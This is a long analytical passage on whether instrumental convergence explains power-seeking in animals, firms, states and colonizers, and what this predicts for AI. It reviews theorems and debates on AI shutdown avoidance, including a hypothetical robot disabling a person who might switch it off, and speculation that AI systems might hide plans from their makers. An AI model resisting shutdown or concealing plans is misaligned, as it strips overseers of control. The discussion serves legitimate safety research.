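If X is true, there should be some mechanism that works in any agent, whatever it is made of. The best-known candidate comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which is also the source of the formula for power given earlier. The paper describes the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward attached to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

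Suppose a robot can either let its owner switch it off for good or stay on and settle permanently in one of three rooms. Only the long run counts, so the best policy is to end up in whichever of these four states has the highest reward. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the states in 24 ways. The off state gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Staying on is therefore optimal for three-quarters of these possible goals, although none of them rewards survival itself.

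Turner and colleagues proved a general result that works in the same way. Suppose relabelling the states can make one set of final states part of a larger set. Then, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many rearrangements of them favour heading for the larger set as favour heading for the smaller. The theorem requires that the two sets don't overlap with the agent's other options. Their formula for power gives a similar result. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average value of one draw. When only the long run counts, being on has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of three draws.

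They apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards to those outcomes therefore make staying alive the better choice, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

The proof assumes an agent that is good at getting what it wants and a world in which some actions close off more possibilities than others. It does not depend on evolution, greed or human nature. Death, bankruptcy and conquest close off many possibilities, so the theorem offers one reason why organisms, firms and states might behave alike despite having different goals.

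Real agents are seldom optimal, but later work relaxes the assumption that they are. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to a broad class of decision-makers that someone could redirect towards different goals. A company that can switch from making soap to making software seems to fit that description better than that of a perfect optimizer. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár then argued that an agent which has learned some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* stresses that Turner and Tadepalli's theorem describes tendencies across many possible goals and does not establish how any particular agent will behave.

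The argument also lacks a step from keeping options open to dominating others. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents who care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also show that more power is not always the better choice. In one of their examples, a route that keeps three resting places open has a power of 3/4, and a more direct route to two of them has a power of 2/3. The direct route is still optimal for two-thirds of randomly drawn goals, because the extra option is only a detour for those goals.

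Thorstad objects to the theorem's reliance on counting states. Suppose designers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or a sophisticated agent would realise that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and treat them as one. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, which would make the number of states each option leads to a poor guide to what agents will do.

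The objection shows how much the argument depends on treating all rearrangements of the rewards as equally relevant. Natural selection doesn't produce goals at random, and neither do company founders or AI developers. The theorem makes a common cause more plausible by showing that power-seeking needs no special motive. Whether it explains the power-seeking observed in the four sources depends on whether their goals are typical of the possible ones.

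### When nobody can say which option gives more power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more general version of the claim and finds a limit to it. He imagines an agent that always chooses the option with the best expected result. We know that it has final goals, but not what they are. One position gives the agent more power than another if it could do everything there that it could do in the other, and something else. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra power improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as more money might, the agent is practically certain to choose that position and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

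Real choices are rarely so one-sided, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney shows that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof compares two positions in a world with a fixed number of possible outcomes, ten in this example. In the first, the agent can veto one outcome, and chance picks evenly among the other nine. In the second, the agent can promote one outcome, giving it a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12.

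| Agent's goal | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the veto and the one that is hard to please prefers promotion, though neither position is simply more powerful. Similarly, a state that is content with its borders might spend its money on fortresses, while one that wants an empire spends it on a fleet. Both are seeking power, but we couldn't predict which state would build what without knowing their goals. The four sources might all seek power only in this loose sense, which would tell us little about what an AI system would try to control.

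The difficulty of ranking positions shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes, because no position is better for any goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless the alternatives are already very attractive or the downsides of seeking power are very large. It may predict little about systems in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet life.

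Power in Tarsney's sense need not come at anyone's expense. If friends ordering pizza would each accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the order. Tarsney expects conflict when agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves open exactly when an agent would gain by disempowering others.

Firms, states and most organisms have nearly always lived among rivals. Colonizers sometimes came closer to absolute power, but only over particular peoples. Most of the record therefore comes from the conditions in which Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict least. If power-seeking is widespread even there, either the common cause is stronger than his analysis suggests or something else also led these agents to seek power.

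## The view that evolution or competition explains all four

According to premise 3, agents seek power because it helps them achieve their goals. Two other explanations cover the same cases. The first is that humans and other animals inherited a wish to dominate, which people bring into companies, governments and expeditions. The second is that agents that fail to expand tend to disappear, whatever their goals, so most of the survivors are ones that expanded.

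The two explanations are easy to confuse because both involve natural selection. On the evolved-drive view, selection produced a motive long ago that operates even where nobody is competing. On the competition view, selection is still happening and can act on things that have no motives.

### A motive that people take with them

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun defended the evolved-drive view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and argue that it doesn't supply the goal. Intelligence helped our often violent primate ancestors gain rank and so leave offspring, which is why people tend to associate it with the wish for dominance. Zador and LeCun think intelligence doesn't produce that wish, any more than horns do.

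Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over females. The two sexes of a species are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference. Zador and LeCun suggest that testosterone is a better predictor of dominance-seeking.

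The elephants count against the idea that intelligence alone makes an animal domineering. They are less of a problem for instrumental convergence, which predicts power-seeking only where power is useful, because high rank benefits male elephants in a way that it doesn't benefit females. But elephants probably don't work out for themselves that high rank is useful, so the example is weak evidence either way.

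The psychologist Steven Pinker applied the same view to colonizers in 2018, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He rejects the argument that a superintelligent AI would treat us as humans have treated less intelligent animals, by domesticating or exterminating them, and as technologically advanced societies have treated less advanced ones, by enslaving or annihilating them. He thinks this confuses intelligence with motivation. In human brains, reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources, because natural selection is a competitive process. A designed mind could have the reasoning without the goals. Pinker's example is the shmoo, a comic-strip creature that uses its ingenuity to barbecue itself for people to eat.

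This explanation also extends to corporations and states, since both consist of people. Rockefeller's evolved drives, for example, could have influenced how Standard Oil behaved. Leaders are also not a random sample of humanity. If running a company or a country appeals most to people who enjoy power, even a mild tendency in the species to seek power could strongly affect its institutions.

Cortés fits the pattern fairly well. He sailed for Mexico even though the governor of Cuba had tried to remove him from command. After landing, he had his men found a town, and its council promptly gave him new authority. This looks like personal ambition, but he also had a practical reason to want legal cover, since he had just defied his governor.

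The explanation does not fit bacteria, which spread until they run out of food but have no wish to dominate anyone. A defender could stretch the word "drive" to include any inherited tendency to spread, but then the view would no longer be about motives and would be hard to distinguish from the competition view. The explanation is also incomplete for institutions. Most employees of a large company have little say in whether it buys a competitor and little to gain if it does, so a defender must explain how individuals' drives shape the company's decisions. If they do so through its leaders, how strongly a company pursues expansion should change noticeably when its leaders change.

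The philosopher Maarten Boudry goes further and uses the evolved-drive view against instrumental convergence itself. In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, he argues that the thesis relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". Organisms have goals that persist across situations, and nearly all of these goals require staying alive, because organisms nearly always had to survive to reproduce. A program's goal can be much narrower. No chess engine resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate, even though this prevents it from winning. Boudry thinks designers should give AI systems goals that apply only while the system is running and are always subject to new instructions.

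The chess engine is weak evidence because Carlsmith's prediction concerns systems that understand what would happen if someone turned them off, and the engine doesn't. Boudry's point about design is stronger. An agent has an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown only if shutdown would frustrate its goal, and designers can build an intelligent agent without choosing a goal of that kind. Whether they can reliably produce the goal they choose is a separate question.

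### The coffee robot and Carlsmith's answer

When LeCun shared the 2019 article online, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with an example, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records. In it, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off that person.

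Let the coffee be worth 1 and let *p* be the chance that the person intervenes. The robot's expected value is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore better for any *p* above zero, even if the robot has no survival instinct or love of power.

LeCun replied that only someone very foolish would build such a machine without a safeguard in its objective, and compared it to building a car without brakes. Zador added that killing people is risky because other people would retaliate. In Russell's example, both replies amount to adding a penalty *c* for pressing the button, so that the robot presses it only if *p* is greater than *c*. Russell is right about what happens when *c* is zero, and LeCun and Zador are right that designers and circumstances can raise *c*. They disagree about whether *c* would be high enough in every situation a powerful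 system might meet. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, similarly said the exchange came down to whether people can deal with the gap between the objectives they specify and what they value.

Alexander Turner, who worked on the theorem about optimal policies, criticized both sides in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, which he wrote as TurnTrout. He complained that nobody had noticed they should be debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent will learn to seek it, given a fixed environment and some beliefs about which objectives the agent might have.

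LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. His evidence was that orangutans don't try to dominate one another. If he is right, the four sources mostly show the effects of hardwired motives rather than instrumental reasons. But orangutans live largely alone and would gain little from ruling others, so instrumental convergence doesn't predict that they would try to.

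Carlsmith replies that the evolved-drive view is often an objection to an argument nobody needs to make. The case for instrumental convergence rests on the usefulness of power, not on humans being power-hungry, so showing that human ambition evolved doesn't refute it.

The answer defends instrumental convergence by making it independent of the historical record, so anyone who relies on that answer can't also count the conquest of Mexico as strong evidence for the theory. If inherited motives would have produced all four kinds of power-seeking anyway, the four cases are no more probable if the theory is true than if it is false. The evolved drive could therefore be the shared flaw in the earlier worked example.

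Carlsmith acknowledges that his answer also leaves a better version of the objection unanswered. Evolution had no goal of producing creatures that leave power alone, and it often favoured those that sought it, but AI developers can try to train the tendency out. If they succeed, an AI system could have an instrumental reason to seek power and still not do so. The human record is poor evidence about how hard it will be to train AI systems this way.

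### Surviving without wanting to

The competition view starts with results. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) asked how economists could predict what firms do if managers don't know enough about the future to maximize profits. He answered that the market selects firms that make a profit, regardless of how or why they made it.

Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An onlooker might admire their foresight, but they were just lucky. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic changes even though no traveller has changed course. Similarly, if firms that take over their competitors outlast those that don't, the firms we see will be expansionist, even if no director ever aimed for dominance.

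But a firm can be profitable without expanding. Alchian insists that survival takes positive profits rather than maximum profits, and that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, even if they all perform poorly. A bakery that covers its costs can stay the same size for a century. To get from survival to power-seeking, the competition view needs the further premise that staying small leads to losses. This is plausible where large firms have much lower costs, as they did in oil refining in the 1870s, but much less plausible for bakeries.

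*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) discusses a stronger claim, made by the economist Stephen Enke in 1951, that competition eventually leaves only the firms that maximize profits, provided that they actively compete and are not isolated monopolies. But by the time Standard Oil dominated American refining, it had escaped much of the competitive pressure that is supposed to explain its growth. Competition therefore explains how a firm becomes dominant better than it explains why the firm keeps defending its dominance.

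Long survival may also be due only to luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is back to even. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players passed the game on to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be going after a thousand years. Anyone who studied only those families might look for some special reason they had lasted. Alchian concludes that we can infer nothing from long survival until we know how many started, and this applies to Rome as well as to firms.

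### States without a government above them

Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No higher authority protects states, so each has to look after itself. States that do this badly suffer for it, and others copy the methods of those that do it well. He thought states' first concern was to keep their position, not to gain as much power as possible, and that they would often join together against whichever state became too strong.

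John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that even states that want only to survive end up competing for dominance. Great powers can always do one another some harm, and none can be sure what the others intend. In his view, each therefore does best to become the strongest state in its region and to stop any other state from doing the same elsewhere.

Waltz's and Mearsheimer's theories bear on AI in different ways, though readers often group them together. Waltz's theory includes an element of selection, but he noted that few states die compared with firms, so imitation and fear must explain most of their behaviour. Mearsheimer's theory hardly needs selection. His states have survival as a goal, and they seek power because it helps them survive in dangerous surroundings. This is instrumental reasoning, and it differs from Omohundro's argument mainly because Mearsheimer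 starts from the goal of survival, while Omohundro derives it from other goals. Mearsheimer's explanation is therefore an example of instrumental convergence rather than a rival to it.

Schmookler's *The Parable of the Tribes* gives a purer version of the competition view. Suppose several tribes live within reach of one another and all but one choose peace. The aggressive tribe may destroy a neighbour, absorb it or drive it away, unless the neighbour becomes powerful enough to defend itself. Power spreads in every case, although only one tribe wanted it. Japan is a fair illustration. After American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, it built a modern army and navy, took Taiwan in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910.

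The parable explains the neighbours' behaviour better than the first aggressor's, because it takes the aggressor's ambition for granted. It also fits some colonizers badly. The Aztecs posed no threat to Spain. Rivalry with Portugal gave the Spanish crown a reason to claim territory before someone else did, but this pressure was far too weak to have eliminated Spain if it had stayed at home.

### Opposite predictions for AI

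If an evolved drive explains the four sources, AI should lack the tendency to seek power unless developers build it in or systems pick it up from human writing. Finding out whether language models do pick it up requires studying those models, not the history of empires. If competition explains the four sources, AI could develop the tendency without inheriting it from us. Developers compete, some systems spread more widely than others, and whatever helps a system spread will become more common.

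An example with made-up numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.5 to X, the statement that goal pursuit itself produces power-seeking, 0.3 to the evolved drive and 0.2 to competition, and thinks that any one of them would have produced all four cases. The four cases then don't change these probabilities. Suppose also that AI seeks power with probability 0.8 if X is right and 0.3 if the evolved drive is the explanation. If competition is the explanation, suppose the probability is 0.7 if AI systems will face the relevant kind of competition and 0.3 if they won't. The overall probability that AI seeks power is then 0.63 with such competition and 0.55 without it.

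The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will face natural selection. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated, none of which requires DNA. The members of a population must vary, they must pass on their characteristics, and some variants must leave more successors than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet these conditions because there will be many of them, developers build new ones by adapting or imitating old ones, and people will copy some designs more than others. He concludes that selection will favour selfish systems, meaning ones whose behaviour spreads their own characteristics at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it.

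Suppose a company uses two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in daily operations that removing it would be costly. The second is more likely to be running next year and to serve as the template for its replacement. Similarly, a system that breaks the law whenever the profit exceeds the expected fine has more options than one that never breaks it, and will sometimes earn more. Hendrycks expects competition between firms, and between countries, to push people to adopt such systems and give them more autonomy. Since a generation of AI systems could be very short, these changes could accumulate quickly.

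### Domestication or wild evolution

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But they point out that dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient breeds because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses a broad definition that includes breeding to show that natural selection applies to AI, but they argue that his conclusion about selfishness holds only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

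Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development is only marginally Darwinian on most of them. Engineers borrow ideas from competitors, so characteristics don't pass only from parent to offspring. They also redesign large parts of a system at once, whereas evolution mostly makes small changes. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which systems to keep. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and AI was domesticated by that standard when Boudry and Friederich wrote, since GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that then competed.

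They don't equate domesticated with safe, because a domesticated animal's traits depend on what the breeder wants, and some breeders want fighting dogs. An army could likewise breed AI systems for lethality while still controlling which ones it copied.

One reply is that AI companies can't simply choose the traits they would like. Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding and thought it made little difference, because people select whatever keeps them competitive. On his view, a company that picks the most profitable system is carrying out natural selection.

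Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to the history of other technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

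These examples show that competition needn't favour dangerous products, but they depend on customers and regulators being able to see the danger. A plane crash is hard to hide, whereas a tendency to seek control might not show up until a system has the opportunity. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. Some results went wrong, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous, but this didn't make the selection blind. Yet they also quote Darwin as saying that humans can select only for external and visible characteristics, which suggests a limit to what breeders can do.

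How much this limit matters depends on how often developers catch the trait. If 1 per cent of AI systems are hard to switch off, and this gives them 10 per cent more successors than other systems in each generation, then 99 per cent of systems will have the trait after a hundred generations if nobody selects against it. If developers detect and discard one in twenty of the systems with the trait in each generation, the share still reaches 45 per cent. If they discard one in ten, it falls below half a per cent, so breeding outweighs competition even though most systems with the trait escape notice each time. The break-even rate is one in eleven, so a somewhat larger advantage or a slightly worse detector would reverse that result.

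A system that understands how its makers select systems might also hide its selfishness on purpose. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is close to circular, because a system would already need to be selfish to protect its selfishness. That is a good reply to Hendrycks, who is trying to explain where the selfishness comes from, but it doesn't address instrumental convergence, which their paper explicitly sets aside. An AI system that wanted only to prove theorems could have a reason to conceal plans that its makers would stop if they knew about them.

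They accept Hendrycks's conclusion under certain conditions. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, and the copies varied, the systems would be like domesticated animals that had gone feral. They would compete for computing time and money, and selection could then favour systems that resist being switched off. This might happen by accident or by design, as in the "Robotic Park" imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce. Because of this danger, Boudry suggests in Human Progress that self-replicating AI should probably be banned.

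Even so, Boudry and Friederich doubt that escape from human control would bring back blind selection. They ask why sufficiently intelligent systems would submit to trial and error when they might plan their own development instead. The systems might have no choice. People with foresight run firms, and those firms still go bankrupt when a competitor does better. A single AI system in charge of everything could perhaps end the competition, but rival systems could each plan carefully and still be subject to it.

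### Telling the explanations apart

All three explanations predict the famous cases, so more famous cases won't help to choose between them. Their predictions differ when an agent's motives, its rivals or the usefulness of power changes while the rest stays roughly the same.

| Situation | Instrumental convergence | Evolved drive | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A less domineering leader takes over | Little change if the goals stay the same | Less power-seeking | Little change, or decline |
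| The agent gains lasting protection from rivals | Power-seeking continues where power still helps | Power-seeking continues | Power-seeking slowly fades |
| The agent's goal is finished | Power-seeking stops | Power-seeking continues | Agents that carry on outnumber those that stop |
| A planner with no human motives and no rivals could use more control | It seeks control | It does not | It does not |

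Leadership is the easiest of these to study. In ancient Athens, citizens filled many offices by lot, while modern politicians have to want office badly enough to campaign for it. If an evolved drive is the main cause, organisations that choose their leaders by lottery should seek less power than similar organisations whose leaders fought for the job. The comparison is always somewhat imperfect, because leaders who dislike dominating people may also change the organisation's goals.

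The speed and manner of change can also help distinguish selection from deliberate choice. Alchian points out that selection can change the make-up of a population without changing any of its members. Suppose a court makes it easier for firms to buy their competitors. If existing firms start buying within months, their managers have probably seen an opportunity. If the old firms carry on as before and gradually lose ground to newcomers that buy, selection is the better explanation. Imitation makes the two harder to tell apart, since a manager may copy a successful rival without knowing why it succeeded. For animals, breeding experiments can help make a similar distinction by changing inherited motives while keeping the surroundings the same.

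The case in the last row of the table would separate instrumental convergence from both rival explanations at once. No organism, firm or state can supply that case, because all of them have evolved motives or a history of competition, but a machine could. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents were rewarded only for hiding or for finding the hiders, yet they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place. They had no ancestors and had read nothing written by humans, so an evolved drive can't explain this. But the teams were competing, and the blocks were useful largely because of the other team. A stricter test would be to train a single agent with no opponent on a task that extra resources make easier, without rewarding it for holding them, and see whether it takes more than comparable agents need.

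## The view that the four sources add little

Sceptics think the four comparisons are worth little because researchers can instead train a machine and watch what it does with spare resources. They also argue that writers may have picked the comparisons to suit the conclusion, that the theory of instrumental convergence may make them unnecessary, and that the agents in question may want far less power than the people who warn about AI suppose.

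### Comparisons picked to fit

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies for AI and doesn't claim that the list is complete. Suppose that only 11 of them suggested that AI will seek power. Four analogies drawn at random would all suggest it about once in a thousand draws. But someone choosing deliberately could pick any of 330 sets of four that all suggest it, so their agreement would not be evidence that AI will seek power.

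In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) accuses writers on AI risk of choosing analogies selectively, and says they are quick to explain why AI is not like a toaster or Google Maps. On a podcast, for example, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small and still tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why Cotra chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever, since developers select AI systems for good behaviour, as breeders have done with dogs but hardly ever with chimpanzees. Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee comparison illustrates how an AI system could turn out dangerous despite a careful upbringing, but says it doesn't show that this is likely.

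The charge of selective evidence also applies to the four sources. Evolved organisms include sheepdogs as well as chimpanzees, so anyone who cites chimpanzees' raids as evidence needs a reason for leaving out sheepdogs.

One reader replied that nobody can judge an analogy without knowing what point it is meant to support. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and it would be silly to object that nobody can pluck a field. On this view, the chimpanzee and retriever analogies can both be apt. The retriever is relevant to what people can achieve when they control an animal's breeding for many generations, and the chimpanzee to what happens when they control only its upbringing. Another reader thought the retriever was the more selectively chosen example, because people have domesticated only a tiny fraction of the world's species.

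Judging each analogy by its point works well for single analogies, but it doesn't fully justify the choice of these four. Their point is that goal pursuit itself leads to power-seeking, and sheepdogs also pursue goals, so they are relevant too. A writer might exclude sheepdogs because people bred them to obey. That rule is at least explicit, but it could also exclude AI, since developers try to make their systems obey.

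Other readers defended analogies in general. One argued that evolution is a major source of evidence about how intelligence arises, and that its differences from machine learning don't justify discarding all of that evidence. Barnett had described his forecast of friendly, closely supervised AI as a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". David Manheim replied that such reasoning is an indirect form of analogy, because it also rests on a hunch about what the future will resemble. With an open analogy, readers can at least see what the argument is. Chris Leong suggested that writers present each analogy alongside a plausible rival and say where between the two they think AI lies.

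Barnett still accepts that analogies can serve as members of a reference class, a set of similar cases whose record gives a starting estimate for a new one. But someone has to look for all the relevant cases, not just the ones that evoke a preferred image. For the four sources, this would mean counting tame animals as well as wild ones, and unambitious firms as well as ambitious ones.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) renewed the criticism, this time of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They object that the book's main chapter on why AI would turn against people contains an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and a longer story about an invented company, but almost no research on real systems. They also reject a comparison between AI and young dragons that grow up and burn their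 keepers, because dragons don't exist and nobody can check how they would behave.

Neither complaint applies to the four sources, which exist and have left records. Barnett and colleagues themselves use a corporation as an analogy, writing that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to go through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them. A pessimist could also cite Microsoft as an example of something that people built and can no longer easily switch off.

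### Does a sound theory need examples?

The redundancy argument holds that the four sources add nothing, whether or not the theory of instrumental convergence is sound. If it is sound, advanced AI will have reason to seek power regardless of what chimpanzees, for example, do, so the comparisons are unnecessary. If it is unsound, chimpanzees must seek power for some other reason, which AI may lack, so the comparisons can't support the prediction that AI will seek power.

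This would be a good argument if we knew whether the theory was sound. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, points out that the theory makes predictions about other intelligent beings as well as about AI. If almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources, then animals and organisations should tend to do both, which we can check. Engineers likewise put weights on test beams to check their calculations.

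A test is informative only if the theory could fail it. In the version of the earlier worked example where a source shows power-seeking with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.3 if X is false, one power-seeking source raises the probability of X from 0.5 to 0.73. One source that shows no power-seeking lowers it from 0.5 to 0.22. Anyone who would count a source that shows no power-seeking against the theory therefore has to count a power-seeking one in its favour.

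Some of Freitas-Groff's findings count against the theory, or at least a simple version of it. Of the eight living species of great ape, only humans are known to have caused widespread extinctions. A defender can plausibly answer that the other seven were never capable of it, but then the theory is little help in predicting how any agent will affect others until someone specifies how capable the agent has to be. Carlsmith similarly observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

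The other half of the dilemma doesn't follow either, because a pattern can be reliable before anyone has explained it correctly. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Similarly, four very different kinds of agent could give us some reason to expect AI to seek power even if Omohundro and Bostrom had the explanation wrong. That reason would be weak, because without an explanation we couldn't say which features of the four matter, or whether AI has them.

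### Most ambition is moderate

Even if the four sources pass the test, they may show too little power-seeking to support the fear of a takeover. Thorstad observes that most people sometimes pursue money, far fewer pursue it when doing so seriously harms others, and very few want control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing, not just because they would be unlikely to succeed.

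Thorstad also denies that this moderation is luck. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help to cross the street. He could help her, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. The harmful options outnumber the helpful one, but this hardly makes him more likely to choose a harmful one. He would want to harm her only if he had turned out a very different person. He expects much the same of a superintelligent system that can learn about morality, even imperfectly. If he is right, the most familiar intelligent agents suggest that advanced AI could want some power without wanting nearly enough to be catastrophic.

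Corporations and states partly confirm this picture. Most companies stay small, most governments aren't trying to conquer anyone, and hardly any organisation of either kind seeks to rule the world. But organisations can accumulate far more than any of their members could use, and as a group they control a large share of resources. Freitas-Groff cites figures that put corporations' share of the world's assets at 54 or 63 per cent, depending on the measure, and government spending in the United States at about 44 per cent of national output.

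These figures overstate how much power has passed from people to organisations. Shareholders own companies, and voters can replace governments. Freitas-Groff concedes that it is hard to separate an organisation's resources from those of the individuals in it. A large share of assets also does not show that anyone took more than the task required, since a refinery counts as an asset even if its owner only wants to refine oil.

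Still, the figures make Thorstad's observation less reassuring. The sources' moderate ambition is a reason to doubt that a single AI system would try to seize everything. It is a weaker reason to think that people would keep control if they handed more and more of the economy to a great many systems that each took slightly more than they needed.

### Pooling the comparisons

Freitas-Groff also tried to quantify the comparisons, using six reference classes for superhuman AI. For each class, the report estimates how often it led to extinction, what share of resources the newcomers captured, or both. The table gives each class's average over the first fifty years.

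| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| New species with greater abilities | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | – |

The entries don't all measure the same thing. Under extinction, the figure for new species is the share of other species that die out, and the figure for products is the share with a serious defect. Under control of resources, the figure for inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms the world, and the figure for AI is a forecast of how much of the economy it could automate.

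Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to new species, then to known threats, and much less to everything else. The resulting estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages of 0.03 and 4 per cent. The estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI will control range from 5 to 60 per cent, with averages of 16 and 26 per cent.

Freitas-Groff calculated each average in two ways, and for extinction the two results differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so someone could accept every number in the report and still be unsure whether the risk was serious or slight. One method is the ordinary weighted average, and the other is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small estimates much more influence. If one reference class suggests a chance of 1 in 10 and another suggests 1 in 100,000, the ordinary average is about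 5 per cent and the geometric mean is about 0.1 per cent.

Some of the figures also look wrong. The geometric mean for control of resources is 0.8 per cent over ten years and 3.3 per cent in the long run, so the fifty-year figure should fall between them, but Freitas-Groff gives 26 per cent. The table gives an average of 31 per cent for AI systems, which is impossible because the lowest estimate in the stated range is 34 per cent.

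The main finding probably survives these errors. Whichever method is used, AI looks considerably more likely to control a large share of resources than to kill everyone. The size of the gap surprised Freitas-Groff, whose explanation is that humans and their organisations have captured a great deal, while inventions have transformed the world several times without ending it. The risk of permanent disempowerment, where people survive but lose control of their future, should lie between the two.

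These numbers describe what happened to resources and to other species, so they are better evidence of how much control capable newcomers end up with than of whether they seek it. Humans helped to wipe out the mammoths without wanting power over them. Similarly, an economy could come to run largely on AI because companies chose to automate, even if no AI system sought anything.

The choice of comparison matters at least as much as the method of averaging. About half of the world's megafauna (its largest animal species) died out after humans spread. If AI is to us as humans were to those animals, the starting estimate is 50 per cent. Freitas-Groff also divides this figure by eight to represent a typical great ape, which gives 6 per cent, and by 450 to represent a typical primate, which gives 0.1 per cent. All three estimates use the same extinctions and differ only in what they assume AI resembles.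 The human figure seems the most relevant to a system that beats the best humans at science or strategy, but it is based on only one species.

Critics call such disputes "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a comparison of its own. Freitas-Groff agrees that there are many reference classes to choose from, but argues that some are more plausible than others and that listing them shows what a given estimate depends on. For instance, anyone who puts the chance of extinction above about 50 per cent has to rely on the megafauna or on something outside the reference classes.

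Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and non-academic, admits choosing the weights partly by intuition, and asks readers not to treat the results as final. The warnings are strongest for the extinction estimate based on AI systems so far. It extrapolates from at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems killed people to the death of eight billion, using statistical curves that all failed tests of fit to the data.

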